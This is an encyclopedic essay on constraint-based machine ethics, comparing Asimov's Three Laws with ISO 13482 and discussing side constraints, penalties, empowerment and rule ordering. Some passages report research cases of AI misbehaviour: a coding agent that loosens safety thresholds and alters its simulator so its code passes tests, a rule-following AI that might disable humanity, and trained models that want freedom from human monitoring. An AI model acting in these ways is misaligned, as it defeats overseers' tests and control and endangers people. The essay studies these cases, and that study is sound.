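# Constraint-based machine ethics: Asimov's laws, ISO 13482 and other rules on what robots must not do

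## What constraints on a robot are, and where they come from

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots act acceptably when no human is controlling them. In one branch, people set constraints, which are conditions that a robot's actions must satisfy, and leave the choice among the remaining actions open. The best-known constraints are fictional, the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. Manufacturers instead use safety standards, and the main one for robots that help people in daily life is ISO 13482. Both are meant to prevent harm such as a home robot knocking someone over, trapping a hand against the worktop or spilling hot tea on someone's lap while fetching a drink, however much time the robot would save by risking it.

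*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined accident involving a robot that helps an elderly woman at home. The robot fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. A neighbour sees her collapsed on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering about, but no alarm has gone out. Winfield and colleagues expect real accidents to be more frequent with robots of this kind than with factory robots. A factory robot typically works behind a safety cage, in a space designed for it, with trained operators. A home robot needs other safeguards because it works without a cage, in rooms where everything keeps moving, and within reach of children and frail people who have had little preparation.

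### Constraint, hazard, harm and risk

A constraint is a condition that an action or its outcome must satisfy, whatever else the action would achieve. For example, a robot that may not exceed walking pace within arm's reach of a person may not do so even to bring someone a drink sooner. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed out that a constraint can be specific, such as obeying posted speed limits, or abstract, such as never harming a human being. It can also be hard, meaning the machine never violates it, or soft, meaning the machine may stretch it to meet other goals, though only hard constraints fit the strict definition above. Philosophers similarly distinguish absolute duties from prima facie duties, which hold unless something weightier overrides them.

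Safety engineers use three more words in a narrower sense than everyday English does. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. A mug of hot tea on the robot's tray is a hazard even if it never spills. The harm would be a scald, and the risk depends on how hot the tea is, how steady the tray is and who is sitting underneath. Serving the tea lukewarm would remove the hazard, while putting a lid on the mug would only lower the risk.

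Winfield and colleagues want designers to consider psychological harm and violations of privacy or dignity as well as bodily injury. Psychological harm occurs, for example, when a user relies too heavily on the robot or comes to believe that it cares for her.

### The Three Laws and the standard

Asimov first stated all three laws in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. Their sense is this:

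1. A robot must not injure a human being, and must not let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or the Second Law.

The second half of the First Law is the inaction clause. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law had already appeared alone in "Liar!" (May 1941). Asimov said that John W. Campbell Jr, the editor of *Astounding*, formulated all three laws in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were implicit in the robot stories Asimov had already written.

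The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, in February 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices, military robots, and robots that fly, float or travel faster than 20 km/h. The standard describes significant hazards and sets requirements to eliminate the risks or reduce them "to an acceptable level". Asimov's First Law has no comparable phrase. A second edition, ISO's *Robotics*, was in the approval phase in June 2026 and extends the subject to service robots in commercial use.

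### Who has to comply

Each of Asimov's laws has "a robot" as its grammatical subject, so the robot itself has to apply the constraint. ISO, by contrast, states that its safety requirements "have to be met by the manufacturer and the supplier".

To avoid crushing a hand against the worktop, a robot under the First Law would have to notice the hand, work out that closing its arm would crush it, and hold back. ISO 13482 refers the manufacturer to a separate standard on the minimum gaps that avoid crushing parts of the body. If the designer leaves a wide enough gap between the robot's moving parts, no hand gets caught between them, and the robot doesn't need to know what a hand is. The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has separate clauses on other dangers of the errand, including collisions, extreme temperatures and instability while carrying loads. The 2014 edition also has a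 clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, but the duty to address them still falls on the manufacturer.

In 2010, at a retreat held by two British research councils, a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences considered whom rules about robots should address. Their text was later formally published as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). In it, they argue that the most important reason Asimov's laws are unsuitable for real use is that they treat robots "as if they were people", while the people who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". The group instead offered five "rules for robotics (not robots)". One is that robots are products, and their makers should design them using processes that assure safety and security. Another is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for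 any given robot.

Asimov's laws and ISO 13482 also differ in who can breach them. A human cannot break Asimov's laws, as The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* notes. If the drink robot scalds someone, the robot has broken the First Law, but that law does not apply to the firm that sold the robot. Under ISO 13482, an inspector can compare the firm's design and risk assessment with the requirements.

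Asimov later partly adopted this view. He wrote that his laws apply to every tool people use: a tool must be safe, must do its job unless that would hurt the user, and must stay in one piece unless the job or someone's safety requires otherwise. A hammer meets the first requirement by having a good handle and doesn't need to know the rule.

### Ethics in the design and ethics in the reasoning

The philosopher James Moor supplied the usual vocabulary for the contrast between the hammer and Asimov's robot. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily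 withdrawals, and a device that warns pilots when they are close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to particular situations and works out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor counts Asimov's robots as explicit agents because they consult their laws before acting. A drink-serving robot with a slow arm, wide gaps and a spill-proof cup holder is an implicit agent. It could in principle conform to ISO 13482 without any ethical reasoning in its software.

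*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) distinguishes implicitly ethical systems, which make acceptable choices because of how their designers specified them, from explicitly ethical ones, which consider right and wrong as they choose. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and that a single machine can be of more than one kind. Suppose the drink robot slows down near anything that moves. Its makers then add a rule that it slows down more for children, and later a program that compares whole routes by the injuries each might cause. The first version is clearly not explicitly ethical and the last clearly is, but the middle one is hard to classify. Moor's scheme has lasted despite this difficulty, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulation in light of the European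 Union's AI Act.

These writers disagree about whether implicit ethics is enough. Moor thought that aiming only for implicit agents is "to be content with too little". Allen and colleagues accepted that a robot which causes harm unknowingly may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but argued that its blamelessness protects nobody, because engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation. They concluded that the system itself must consider possible harmful consequences when it chooses its actions. Boden and colleagues were content to group robots with household appliances and children's toys, which already have safety rules and tests.

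The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because who is responsible for a robot is a separate question from what its software contains. A manufacturer can meet its own obligations by installing a program that reasons about harm. Dennis and Fisher, who build and verify such programs, hold that the developer or deployer is responsible for making sure the reasoning is ethical, because the machine is not a full moral agent.

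### Written rules and learned behaviour

In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach gave the usual names to the ways of building acceptable behaviour into a machine. A top-down approach turns a principle that people have already stated into a procedure for the machine to apply. A bottom-up approach has the machine learn acceptable behaviour from data or experience, perhaps through something like a child's moral development, though Allen and colleagues wondered how reliable that would be, since it is unreliable in humans. Hybrid approaches combine the two. In one that Dennis and Fisher mention, the system learns how good or bad various outcomes are and then feeds those values into a theory that people wrote beforehand.

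The Three Laws are top-down because the text comes first and the robot's behaviour has to fit it. ISO 13482 is also top-down, if the term covers a committee's list of hazards as well as a philosopher's theory. This division is separate from Moor's. A robot that has learned from recordings of many kitchens to keep its distance from people, without representing why, is bottom-up and implicit. Its manufacturer can still add a written speed limit.

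Written rules have the practical advantage that people can check them. Dennis and Fisher observe that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, because computer scientists have long experience of proving things about programs that manipulate explicit symbols. Verifying purely learned behaviour gives probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions. One of Dennis and Fisher's own programs used Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics to choose among a robot's possible tasks. They picked the laws despite what they call "obvious shortcomings".

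### Duties as well as prohibitions

Prohibitions make up only a small part of the Three Laws and of safety standards, though people often describe both as lists of things a robot must not do. The only pure prohibition in Asimov's laws is the first half of the First Law, which a robot could obey forever by standing still. The inaction clause rules that out, so a robot that stands still while the woman is on the floor and the telephone line is working breaks the First Law. The Second Law requires it to fetch the drink when she asks, and the Third to look after itself.

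Asimov included the inaction clause because of Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", whose version of the commandment against killing adds that one need not try too hard to keep other people alive. The resulting duty is very large, and Moor remarks that it might oblige robots we wanted as servants to roam the world preventing harm. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some robots have a First Law without the clause, and only that version is a simple "must not".

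ISO 13482 consists largely of requirements to do something, and these fall on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, design the robot so that it can stop and keep its balance, verify the result and supply a user manual. In the introduction, ISO defines "shall" as a requirement, "should" as a recommendation, "may" as a permission and "can" as a possibility. Only a "shall" is a constraint in the strict sense.

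None of this amounts to an inaction clause, because ISO limited the standard to hazards associated with the use of the robots. If the woman trips over the robot, the standard covers the hazard. If she faints in her armchair, the hazard doesn't come from using the robot, and on a plain reading of the scope the manufacturer doesn't have to build a machine that would notice. The robot that Winfield and colleagues imagined falls between these cases, because its makers had offered the alarm as one of its functions, and a user who trusts an alarm may go without other help. Asimov's First Law would require the robot to act in all three cases.

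## Constraints compared with goals

A constraint determines which actions a robot may take but not which one it should take, so a constrained robot also needs a way to rank the permitted actions. Goal-based ethics uses only a ranking. The robot chooses the action whose expected results score best on some measure of value, and harm to people matters only because it lowers the score.

### The two decision rules

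Let A be the set of actions the robot can take. Let V(a) be the expected value of an action a, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result.

- A goal-based robot chooses the action in A with the highest V(a).
- A constrained robot first removes from A every action that breaks a constraint. From the remaining set, C, it chooses the action with the highest V(a).

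The constrained rule gives no answer when C is empty, so designers need to leave at least one permitted action, usually standing still.

For example, a hospital robot carrying medicine to a patient could take a fast route worth 10, take a slow route worth 6, or wait, which is worth 0. On the fast route, it is certain to knock a bystander. The constraint-based version forbids the robot from knocking anyone, while the goal-based version gives the knock a penalty, w.

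| Action | Score with the penalty | Allowed under the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 − w | No |
| Slow route | 6 | Yes |
| Wait | 0 | Yes |

The goal-based robot takes the fast route whenever w is below 4, and the two routes tie when w is exactly 4. The constrained robot never takes the fast route, whatever the delivery is worth.

If w is 5, both robots take the slow route, and an observer could not tell them apart. Now suppose a broken lift blocks the slow route and the patient gets worse, making the delivery worth 1,000. The goal-based robot scores 995 for the fast route and 0 for waiting, so it takes the fast route and knocks the bystander. The constrained robot waits. Obeying the constraint gave up 4 units of value on the ordinary day and gives up 1,000 now. If the knock would bruise the bystander and the delay would kill the patient, most people would say the constrained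 robot chose wrongly. If the bystander is elderly and might break a hip, the answer is less clear, and the goal-based robot gets it right only if someone set w with frail bystanders in mind.

### Nozick's side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the constrained rule its best-known defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the passage *Side constraints*, he imagines an "ultraminimal state" that monopolises force but protects only the people who buy its protection. Its supporters care enough about rights to want a monopoly on force, yet they leave anyone who cannot pay undefended. Nozick argued that this is consistent if they treat rights as limits on what anyone may do, rather than as something to secure as widely as possible. A home robot follows the same kind of rule if it never knocks anyone over but does nothing about a loose rug that someone could trip on.

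Nozick saw rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done". He rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to keep the total number of violations down. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates the difference with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill several people by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If respect for rights is a goal, the sheriff should punish him, since one violation is better than several, but if rights are side constraints, he must not.

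According to the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022), Nozick does argue for rights, though not until the book's third chapter. Critics sometimes accuse him of simply assuming them. He argues that persons are separate. Someone who puts up with the dentist's drill gets a healthy tooth later, so the same person has both the pain and the benefit. In the hospital corridor, the bystander gets the bruise and the patient gets the medicine. Subtracting w from 1,000 treats them as if they were one person accepting a harm for a larger benefit. Nozick drew on Kant's principle that people are ends and that others may not sacrifice or use them for further purposes without their consent.

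The fact that people are separate explains why harming one to help another needs a special justification, but it doesn't show that no benefit could ever be large enough. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes this objection, accusing Nozick of an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". Pomona College adds that the rights we ordinarily recognise have many exceptions, so they may be only partial constraints. Nozick left open in a footnote whether side constraints still apply when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror".

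Many later philosophers have settled for a weaker view. Deontology is the family of moral theories in which duties and prohibitions do not depend mainly on how good the results are. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) describes a popular moderate version in which the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely so. Suppose harm counts fifty times as much as benefit, and the knock does 5 units of harm. The robot then refuses to knock the bystander for any benefit below 250 units, but knocks them for a benefit of 1,000. This gives the answer most people want in the blocked corridor, but someone has to choose the multiplier, and the rule is no longer a constraint in the strict sense.

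### Doing harm, allowing harm and the five knocks

The patient suffers while the constrained robot waits. Defenders of constraints usually reply that causing a harm is worse than allowing one of the same kind. D'Alessandro illustrates this with two cases in which one person dies and three live. It seems wrong to kill one person for their organs to save three others, but permissible to let one person drown in order to save three.

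The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law removes this distinction. In the blocked corridor, a robot under that law does wrong whether it knocks the bystander or waits. ISO 13482 is closer to Nozick's view, since it covers only hazards that come from using the robot.

A harder puzzle arises when breaking a rule once would prevent several breaches of the same rule. Suppose five other delivery robots with faulty brakes are each about to knock someone. The medicine robot can reach the emergency switch in time only by knocking one person on the way. If knocks are bad enough to forbid, it seems strange to forbid one that would prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and D'Alessandro traces it to Samuel Scheffler's work of 1982. The most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative. Each agent's rule is "do not knock anyone yourself", not "keep the total number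 of knocks low".

That answer does not cover a robot whose brakes are failing and which could avoid knocking into five people this afternoon by knocking into one now. According to *Consequentializing Constraints*, side constraints in Nozick's sense still forbid knocking into the one, even when the agent's purpose is to minimise its own breaches. D'Alessandro cites several philosophers who hold the opposite, that one has a duty to commit the smaller number of violations now. A programmer would have to choose between software that tests each action against the rule in turn, which is consistent with Nozick's view, and software that picks the plan with the fewest expected breaches overall, which is not.

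### Can a large penalty replace a constraint?

For a fixed list of actions with known values, a constraint is equivalent to a goal with a large enough penalty w. Any w above 4 reproduces the constraint on the ordinary day, and any w above 1,000 reproduces it in the blocked corridor. But the designers have to choose w before they know what the robot will be carrying, so w must exceed the most that any delivery could be worth. Making w infinite creates another problem when outcomes are uncertain, because if every movement carries a tiny chance of a knock, every movement scores minus infinity.

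The case of the five faulty robots is harder to capture with a penalty. A robot that subtracts w for every knock, whoever causes it, scores −w for reaching the switch and −5w for not intervening. It reaches the switch for any positive w, and raising w only widens the gap. To reproduce the constraint, the designers must subtract w only for knocks that this robot causes, and only for those it would cause now. Philosophers call this kind of rewriting consequentialising. It can work, but it writes the constraint into the measure of value, so calling the constraint a goal only changes how it is described.

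Penalties can also fail when designers want to limit something that comes in degrees, such as force or speed. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compare two ways of meeting such a limit in machine learning. The constrained problem is to minimise a cost f(x) while keeping an unwanted quantity g(x) at or below a stated level ε. The penalised problem is to minimise f(x) + c·g(x), where c is a fixed weight. If f and g are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), then under mild conditions some value of c makes the constrained solution a solution of the penalised problem too. Otherwise there may be no such value.

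Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below ε. One can read x as how hard a robot drives, cos x as the work left undone and sin x as the force if it hits someone. With ε at 0.5, the constrained solution is x = π/6, a third of the way along the range, where the force is exactly 0.5. In the penalised problem, every weight c below 1 gives π/2, which is full force, and every c above 1 gives 0, which means no work. At c = 1 the two extremes tie, so no weight produces the moderate setting the designers wanted.

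Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to the violation itself, such as the medicine robot's w. Their other two complaints apply more widely. One is that finding the right weight can take repeated training. In a test that required removing at least half of a neural network's connections, the search for a suitable c took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one. The other complaint is about accountability. An inspector can check a stated limit of 0.5, and raising it to 0.7 is a visible change, while lowering c has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

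They recommend methods that adjust the weight during training, raising it while the system violates the limit and lowering it when the system is well within the limit. They would keep fixed penalties for soft preferences. They also warn that a system that stays within the limit on the training data may violate it on new data.

### What each approach demands of the designer

A bystander who knows the rule can predict what the constrained robot will do in the corridor, but would need to know the value of the medicine, the state of the slow route and w to predict what the goal-based robot will do. A tester can look for a single knock without deciding how much a knock matters. The rule also doesn't require anyone to write down everything that is good about a hospital, and the robot can always obey it by standing still, provided that nobody walks into the robot.

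In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical reason to worry about specifying a machine's goal. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it scores actions directly, as when a machine learns to imitate what people do. In one of their examples, a highly capable coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a huge blackout.

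They prove that the designers would have to give such an agent at least K/p bits of information for its goal to be safe. K grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. Since any exact future is hard to reach, p is tiny and the bound is enormous. In the coding example, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes as fallbacks. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent acting at random on the grid would achieve almost nothing, good or bad.

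The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since people who dislike one blackout also dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes together, and they argue that the bound stays large. They also note that designers can patch a goal against any single failure they have identified, but cannot list all the failures in advance. Constraints have the same problem if designers simply add a list of prohibitions to a powerful goal. A rule that permits only a short list of known actions avoids this problem, but it also prevents the machine from finding a solution nobody had thought of.

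*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the literature, reports similarly mixed views of deontology. Researchers say that it is straightforward to implement, gives precise guidance and supports cooperation. They also say that the rules are rigid and can conflict, that a machine needs background knowledge to interpret them, and that the approach depends entirely on having good rules.

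Rigid rules can cause problems even in small decisions. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a small humanoid robot, Nao, that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, a ban on overriding patients would make the robot accept the refusal even when missing the dose is dangerous. A rule to report every refusal would make it a nuisance and an informer. The researchers who programmed the robot instead had it balance securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing harm and respecting the patient's choice. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. A learning program used cases that people had already judged to derive the principle for when the robot should challenge the patient. The robot alerts an overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. The researchers argued that forbidding every action that might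 raise ethical concerns would sacrifice much of the good that robots could do. However, their robot chose among only a few options.

### Empowerment in place of the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed a goal that would not require the robot to understand words such as "harm". Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it will later perceive. For a single step it is

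E(r) = max I(S′; A | r),

where r is the state of the world, A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the sensor reading carries about the action. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. For longer horizons, A becomes a sequence of actions and S′ the reading at the end.

Suppose a robot on a grid of floor tiles can try to move in four directions and can sense where it ends up. In the open it can reach four different tiles, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and leave it where it was, so there are only three distinguishable results and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. In a locked cupboard, every move has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also lower when the results of moves are unpredictable. The robot calculates the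 empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. Options count whether or not the robot uses them, so it may stay near a cliff edge without ever stepping off.

Salge and Polani offer a version of this measure for each of Asimov's laws:

- For the First Law, the robot maximises the human's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser that is dangerous to people but harmless to the robot bars a person's way, and the best position for the robot is in the beam, blocking it.
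- For the Second Law, it maximises the influence of the human's actions on the robot's own sensors. This keeps it within reach and favours reliable reactions, which a person could learn to use as gestures of command. It is still far from obeying a spoken order.
- For the Third Law, it maximises its own empowerment, which falls to zero if it breaks down. An earlier experiment used this measure to keep a real robot away from walls and narrow gaps while it followed a person.

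This is goal-based ethics, and it works in some cases that simple prohibitions handle badly. Salge (2017), in *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, notes that a robot with the rule "don't push humans" could not push someone clear of a falling object. A robot that protects empowerment could push them, because a shove removes fewer of the person's options than the object would. By the same reasoning, it might well knock into the bystander to reach a dying patient.

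The measure would also barely register an insult, or pain that passes without limiting what someone can do. The time horizon matters just as much. Salge argues that empowered robots would not imprison people for their own protection, as the robots do in the film *I, Robot*, because confinement takes away options. That is true over a few seconds or minutes. But Salge and Polani accept that the horizon would have to be much longer to allow for restrictions that benefit people in the end, such as environmental laws. A robot that looks decades ahead could count locking someone in their home as a gain if it kept them alive and active for longer.

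In practice, the robot also has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do, and the computation grows steeply with the planning horizon and the number of possible actions. The three measures also have to be combined. Under a strict priority order, the robot would keep finding small improvements to human empowerment and never get to the other two measures. With a weighted sum, someone has to choose the weights. In an earlier computer game that used such a sum, the robot companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then dealt with the enemies. That breaks Asimov's order, though a player might prefer it to losing the companion. Salge and Polani suspect that concern for human empowerment over a long enough horizon would produce the other two behaviours by itself, but they had tested these ideas only in simple demonstrations. They present the measures as a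 guide to behaviour alongside the robot's main task, not as a complete ethics.

### Would a rule-following AI be safe?

D'Alessandro argues that a very capable deontological AI, one that obeys strong rules against harm, could be moral by its own standards and still threaten human survival. This contradicts the common expectation that such rules would at least make a machine safe. He separates moral alignment, which means acting on rules with a good claim to be moral, from safety, which means not unduly harming or endangering people. A system can also be safe without being moral, as a dishonest chatbot may be if only a few wary researchers can talk to it.

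The argument begins with the moderate view that an act is justified only if its benefits greatly exceed its harms. A child will suffer as well as enjoy life, and in a typical life the good does not vastly exceed the bad, so on this view having children is wrong. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill used similar premises to argue for paralysis, the conclusion that an agent, such as a robot, should do as little as possible. If a robot holds a lift door, it delays someone by a few seconds, which may change which child that person conceives years later. The robot would then have helped to cause every harm in that child's life, whereas by doing nothing it would only have allowed harms to happen.

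D'Alessandro argues that such an AI might not simply switch itself off and leave people alone, because it may foresee that people will use it to help create vast numbers of new beings, for instance by settling other planets. If it aims to minimise its own future wrongs, it may decide to disable humanity first. If it refuses to commit any wrong along the way, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and a very capable system might succeed. He thinks other forms of deontology do no better. Some deny that numbers count, and one proposal in that tradition is to decide by a weighted lottery. Given a choice between human extinction and the death of half the population, the lottery would lead to extinction one time in three.

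D'Alessandro sees two problems with the obvious fix, which is to add absolute bans to the moral theory. The bans may contradict the theory, leaving it unclear what the machine should do, and there is no accepted way to apply absolute bans to acts that are merely risky.

Some of these steps can be challenged. Charlotte Unruh replies to the paralysis argument that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when, judged in advance, the act does not raise anyone's risk of harm. Holding the lift door does not raise anyone's risk, so it is permissible. D'Alessandro thinks this reply is right, but his argument about having children does not depend on paralysis. The most violent scenario requires the AI to treat its own future wrongs as a total to minimise, which Nozick's side constraints forbid. That objection does not defeat the persuasion scenario. D'Alessandro allows that theories in Nozick's tradition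 may avoid some of these problems, but he doubts that they offer a simple route to safety. Replying to comments on a draft he had posted online in 2023, he agreed that powerful AI would be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering".

These arguments concern a powerful system that applies a whole moral theory to everything it does. A single rule against knocking people over, by contrast, has no implications for whether they should have children. D'Alessandro says his doubts need not extend to weaker or more specialised machines.

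Recent experiments on language models support his separation of morality from safety, though the clearest result concerns virtue and subordination rather than deontology. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different kinds of written principles. Models trained to be virtuous did especially well at refusing harmful requests, but with more of this training they also showed more traits that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as wanting freedom from human monitoring. Models trained to be subordinate to humans showed the fewest of those traits but were the easiest to misuse. A robot with Asimov's Second Law, which requires obedience to humans, but no First Law would also be easy to misuse.

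A companion experiment did include deontology. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on deontological, consequentialist, virtue-based or subordinate principles, using examples of only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. All four sets of principles made the model safer across many other kinds of request. But the sets ranked differently after this narrow training than after training on all kinds of request, so a developer who picked the set that scored best on familiar requests might not have picked the one that works best on new ones.

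## Asimov's laws as a ranked list of rules

A robot with several constraints needs a way to choose what to do when they conflict. Asimov ranked his laws, so the Second gives way to the First, and the Third gives way to both. Read literally, this is a strict priority order, in which a lower law affects only the choice between options that are equal under every higher law.

### How the order picks an action

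Give each action *a* three scores, with lower scores being better. Let h(a) be the harm to people that the action causes or fails to prevent, d(a) how far it departs from orders, and s(a) the damage to the robot. The robot prefers action a to action b if:

- h(a) < h(b); or
- h(a) = h(b) and d(a) < d(b); or
- h(a) = h(b), d(a) = d(b) and s(a) < s(b).

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

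Suppose a woman tells her robot to fetch her glasses from the study. A toddler is playing in the narrow hallway, and the only other route is out the back door and through the rain.

| Option | Harm | Disobedience | Damage to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past the toddler | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round through the rain | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot first compares its options by harm and rejects the hallway. It then compares the rest by disobedience and rejects staying put, which leaves going out into the rain. It never compares damage, so it would make the same choice even if the rain were certain to destroy it. Damage would matter only if there were two harmless ways to the study, and the robot would then take the drier one.

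Exact ties on harm are rarer in practice than in an example with whole numbers, because nearly every movement near people carries some risk. If the garden route has a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone and staying put has none, the robot must stay put under the strict order, however often the woman asks. Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), which treats the robot stories as thought experiments in design, points out that Asimov's robots often cannot act without some risk to a human. To be useful, they have to judge how much risk is tolerable. A designer could build in that judgement by counting every risk below some cut-off as zero, but the Three Laws contain no cut-off.

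### Why Speedy circles the pool

Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) introduced the ranking, but the robot in the story does not follow it. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, will die of heat unless they can repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. They need selenium, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and the positions Donovan has plotted for the robot form a rough circle around the pool.

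Powell works out the reason. Speedy is a very expensive model, so the manufacturer strengthened his Third Law. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law has a weak effect on him. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches. At a certain distance, his drive to turn back equals his drive to go on.

A simple equation reproduces this. The story contains no figures, so the ones here are invented. Let o be the strength of the order, p the strength of self-preservation and r the distance from the pool in miles. Let the danger at distance r be G/(1 + r), so that it is greatest, at G, beside the pool. Speedy advances while o is larger than pG/(1 + r) and retreats while it is smaller. The two are equal at

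r* = pG/o − 1.

If G = 10, an ordinary robot with p = 1 and a firm order of o = 20 never faces a push greater than 10, so it walks to the pool. For Speedy, with the same G but p = 2 and o = 10, the balance point is one mile from the pool. The equation fixes only his distance, so every point on a circle of that radius satisfies it. It does not explain why he keeps running or why he sings Gilbert and Sullivan, which Powell blames on what the stalemate does to Speedy's brain.

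The engineers first try to drive Speedy away by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. The gas raises G in the equation. At G = 15, the balance point moves out to two miles, and it moves back to one when the gas disperses. Speedy moves the same way in the story, retreating and then drifting back to his circle.

If the laws were strictly ranked, there would be no balance point for Speedy to circle at. As far as he knows, nobody's life depends on the selenium, so all his options are equal under the First Law. Going to the pool obeys his order and circling does not, so the Second Law decides the choice before damage to himself is considered. He would have gone straight into the gas, protecting himself only as much as delivering the selenium required. The compromise in the story satisfies neither the Second Law nor the Third, because Speedy brings back nothing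 and is limping after several hours near the gas.

So the Second and Third Laws work as weights, although their wording describes a ranking. The First Law comes closer to a strict rule. Powell breaks the stalemate by walking out into sunlight that will kill him. An older robot, built never to move without a rider, ignores his order to stay away and comes to rescue him. Speedy hesitates longer, then carries him to the shade. Afterwards Donovan sends Speedy for selenium "at all cost", and he returns in 42 minutes. That fits the equation, since a large enough o removes the balance point, but it is a poor test because Donovan also sent Speedy to a different pool, which may have had no gas.

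Asimov still gave the laws weights in his later novels. Clarke quotes one passage in which the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second on some planets than on Earth, and another in which harm by action generally outweighs harm by inaction. He concludes that the force of each law depends on the particular machine, its circumstances and what people have told it before.

### Orders that destroy the robot

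Strengthening Speedy's Third Law was sensible because, under a strict ranking of the laws, even a careless or malicious instruction outranks the robot's existence.

Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) shows how malicious orders can exploit this ranking. Andrew, a household robot, has won his freedom in court but must still follow the Three Laws. As he walks to the library, bullies order him to take off his clothes and then to dismantle himself. The First Law forbids fighting back because that could hurt them, and the Second Law forbids refusing. Dismantling himself would break only the Third Law, which requires self-preservation and ranks lowest, so the strict ranking selects it. A member of the family that owned him arrives before he does so.

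The bullies have this power because all humans count equally under the ranking. Clarke notes that even a robot's owner has no special claim to obedience, so a stranger can cancel the owner's instructions. In a later novel, a robot questions an order to destroy itself and needs a legitimate reason before complying. Giving the Third Law more weight in this way would protect Andrew, but it is also what left Speedy running in circles. Ranking the people who give the orders would avoid the stalemate, but the robot would then have to know who everyone is and what authority they have.

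### With and without the inaction clause

"Little Lost Robot", in the collection *I, Robot* (Asimov 1950), is set at a government research base where the staff sometimes work briefly in a weak gamma field. Half an hour of exposure does them no harm, but the robots drag them out anyway because a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Gamma rays wreck robot brains, so in stronger fields the robots destroy themselves before they reach anyone. Ordering them to keep out has no effect, because obedience ranks below human safety. The ranking has no cut-off for small risks, so a remote chance of harm to a person outweighs the certain loss of the robot.

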